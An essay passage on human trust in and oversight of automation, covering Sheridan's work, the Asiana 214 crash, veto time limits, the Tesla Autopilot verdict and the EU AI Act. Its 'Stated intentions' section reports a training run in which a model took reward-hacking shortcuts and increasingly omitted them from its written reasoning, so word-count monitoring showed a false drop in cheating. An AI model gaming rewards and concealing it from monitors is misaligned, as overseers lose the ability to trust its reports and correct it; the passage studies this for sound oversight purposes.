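Only some of these are good reasons to trust the satnav, so the list explains why people trust machines better than it explains when they should. The driver's dependence on the satnav doesn't improve its routes, and she can become familiar with a device that has been right only by luck so far.

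Too much or too little trust in automation can do harm. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse", which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. They call neglecting helpful automation "disuse". For example, if a heart monitor raises nineteen false alarms for every real one, a nurse who has responded to the false alarms may silence the real one. If the monitor has never been wrong, the nurse may stop looking at the patient and miss a problem that the monitor does not measure.

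In 2014, Sheridan advised pilots and controllers to keep in mind what they could reasonably expect from automation and where its limits were. He thought appropriate trust in such an "alien being" took training, time and interaction. The machine must also behave the same way long enough for people to learn what to expect, and a software update can immediately make some of that experience useless.

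### Stated intentions

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explication of intention that Sheridan had in mind. A supervisor can read the plan and object to it. But training can change what a model writes about its plan without improving its behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty had reached the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, meaning it took shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

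Words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. A supervisor who counted the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

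The reasoning was still useful, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. But when it mentioned none, a supervisor could not tell from the reasoning alone whether it had taken one. A satnav announces a turn because it is on the calculated route, but a language model produces both its stated plan and its solution, and training can make the two diverge. Someone therefore has to check the stated plan against the work.

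Supervisors may not know how much control a model has over its stated reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist.

### Asiana 214

A machine can also follow its programming exactly and still surprise the people in charge of it. Sheridan uses the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as an example. The accident report, which he quotes, describes this sequence:

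1. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster to reach the correct glidepath, and selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed".
2. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the system began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which can control airspeed by adjusting the engines, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
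4. The pilot pitched the nose down, and the aircraft descended faster.
5. Neither the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring nor the observer noticed the change to HOLD.
6. The aircraft lost altitude and then airspeed. At 100 feet the crew tried to abandon the landing, but it was too late, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage struck the seawall.

Sheridan uses this account, in which no part of the machinery breaks down, to illustrate Wiener's comparison of the computer to a golem, which obeys its instructions literally. The pilot wanted to descend, but the selected mode and altitude were instructions for the autopilot to climb. Moving the levers then made the crew responsible for the airspeed, and none of them realized it.

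The accident report listed "expectancy, workload, fatigue and automation reliance" as causes. Sheridan wrote that one answer was to train pilots better in the logic of the modes and have them follow procedure more closely. This has some merit, because pilots learn early to watch their airspeed on an approach, and any of the three people in the cockpit could have done so. But he also asked whether some systems had become too complex for busy operators to understand and use with confidence, especially if they rarely needed a particular mode. His question about design seems more important, because an autothrottle that nearly always holds the right speed gives pilots little reason to keep checking it, and training has to counteract that experience on every flight.

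### When a veto comes too late

The Asiana crew had full authority over the aircraft, but they didn't realize in time that they needed to use it. They were partly out of the loop and had lost track of what the automation was doing.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to Bainbridge's 1983 paper of the same name, Strauch (2017) explains why it is hard to watch a machine and wait for it to fail. People get worse at visual monitoring after about half an hour. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, operators noticed failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. A supervisor who has to act quickly also has very little information to go on, because she has had no time to check the state of the plant, and loss of skill makes all these problems worse.

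Bainbridge suggested alarms, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. She also suggested practice in a simulator, although operators cannot rehearse a fault that no one has thought of. Third, she suggested that the plant shut itself down when it detected a failure, if that was safe.

At one of Sheridan's levels of automation, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. This seems to leave her in charge only if she can use the veto in time. Sheridan asked whether an air traffic controller, alerted by the automation to a possible collision, would have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft.

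Suppose a system finds two aircraft on course to pass too close together. While the controller is on the phone about another flight, the system proposes turning one of the aircraft and will send the instruction in 15 seconds unless she objects.

| What the controller does | Time taken | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the call and finds the two aircraft on the screen | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
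| Works out why the system wants the turn | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Sees that the turn leads into a storm and decides against it | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Presses the veto button | 1 second | 22 seconds |

The system sends the instruction 7 seconds before she can veto it. She could press the button earlier, but then she would be guessing about a possible collision.

A longer limit is also risky, because the aircraft keep getting closer while the system waits. The designer cannot simply use the average time, because, as Sheridan noted, some people take much longer than average to understand a situation, especially under stress. If half of controllers need more than 22 seconds, a 22-second limit gives that half no useful veto. A person who supervises several machines may also get two requests at once. Afterwards, anyone reading the log will see that the controller had a chance to object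 and did not take it.

Sheridan also considered the reverse arrangement, in which the machine takes over if a person does not act within a fixed time, at least to "buy time" for her to recover. He asked whether designers could define such situations well enough, and how long the machine should wait before taking control.

### Drivers as a backup

In a 2016 review of research on how people and robots interact, Sheridan applied the same worry to cars. According to *Robots may be able to lift, drive, and chat* (2016), a summary provided by HFES, he claimed that no human driver would stay alert enough to take over a Google car quickly if the automation failed. He also noted that self-driving technology did not account for the eye contact and hand signals that drivers exchange.

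One solution is to stop relying on a driver. Google's car project became Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, and Carscoops reported after a court ruling in February 2026 that driverless Teslas were already on public roads in Austin, Texas. These cars are consistent with Sheridan's claim that drivers make a poor backup. If he was right, a car that needs a driver as backup may be a worse design than one that doesn't.

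Tesla's Autopilot needed an attentive driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was severely injured.

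In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent in *Benavides v. Tesla*, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). It awarded about $243 million against Tesla: $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages for the two to share. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had helped enable the driver's inattention. This reasoning is close to Sheridan's position that designers should plan for inattention, although one crash is weak evidence about drivers in general.

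Tesla held McGee solely at fault. EVANNEX's *Tesla fined 243 million over a 2019 autopilot related fatal crash* quotes a company statement that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. If so, the crash resembles Asiana 214, in which the pilot's hand on the thrust levers ended the automatic control of airspeed. McGee was looking for his phone and may not have realized that he had overridden Autopilot.

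Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and its allies want the court to vacate the verdict, partly because they think it would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment. If the court won't do that, they want it to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

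The two sides also disagree about an agreement they made before the trial. Industrial Equipment News' *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million* reports that Tesla interprets the agreement as limiting punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation. That share is about $43 million, so Tesla would pay $172 million in total. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensation, including the driver's share. If Tesla's $43 million is 33 per cent of the compensation, the full amount is about $130 million, and a limit of three times that would not reduce the $200 million in punitive damages.

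### Rules made in advance

The jury divided the responsibility six years after the crash, whereas Sheridan wanted developers to allocate it beforehand. He wrote in 2014 that when hardware fails, people can usually detect the fault and blame the automation or whoever designed, installed or maintained it. More often, the situation is "murky". The weather may be unusual, the software may not quite suit the situation, or the people involved may have slightly misunderstood what information the automation had or what it was doing. He concluded that system developers needed an automation policy with "clear guidelines allocating authority and responsibility".

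It makes sense to allocate authority and responsibility together. If people answer only for what they had a real chance to change, whoever chose the 15-second veto window is responsible for the turn, not the controller. But developers who write their own guidelines have a financial reason to leave responsibility with the controller, which is an argument for putting at least some of the rules into law.

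The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does part of this. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Organizations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A veto that takes 22 seconds to use but expires after 15 would probably fail this test, though confirming that would require measuring both times. The article also leaves open who is liable if a well-equipped overseer makes a mistake.

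A company can also build rules about authority into the machine. For example, it can rank human control above finishing a task, so that an AI agent must accept an order to stop and must fail a task rather than work around a restriction. This makes it clear who may overrule whom. It also limits the danger Wiener described, because the agent may not evade its supervisor to carry out its instructions. But the supervisor still has to notice that something is wrong, and the Asiana crew noticed too late.

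Stopping a machine does not always make things safe, either. Sheridan warned that shutting off the automation and taking manual control is harder than it looks, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes much more than designers expect. If a hospital stops an AI agent halfway through moving patient records to a new database, doctors may find some records in the old system and some in the new. The rules would therefore have to cover how the agent must leave the records when someone stops it, and who must finish the move.
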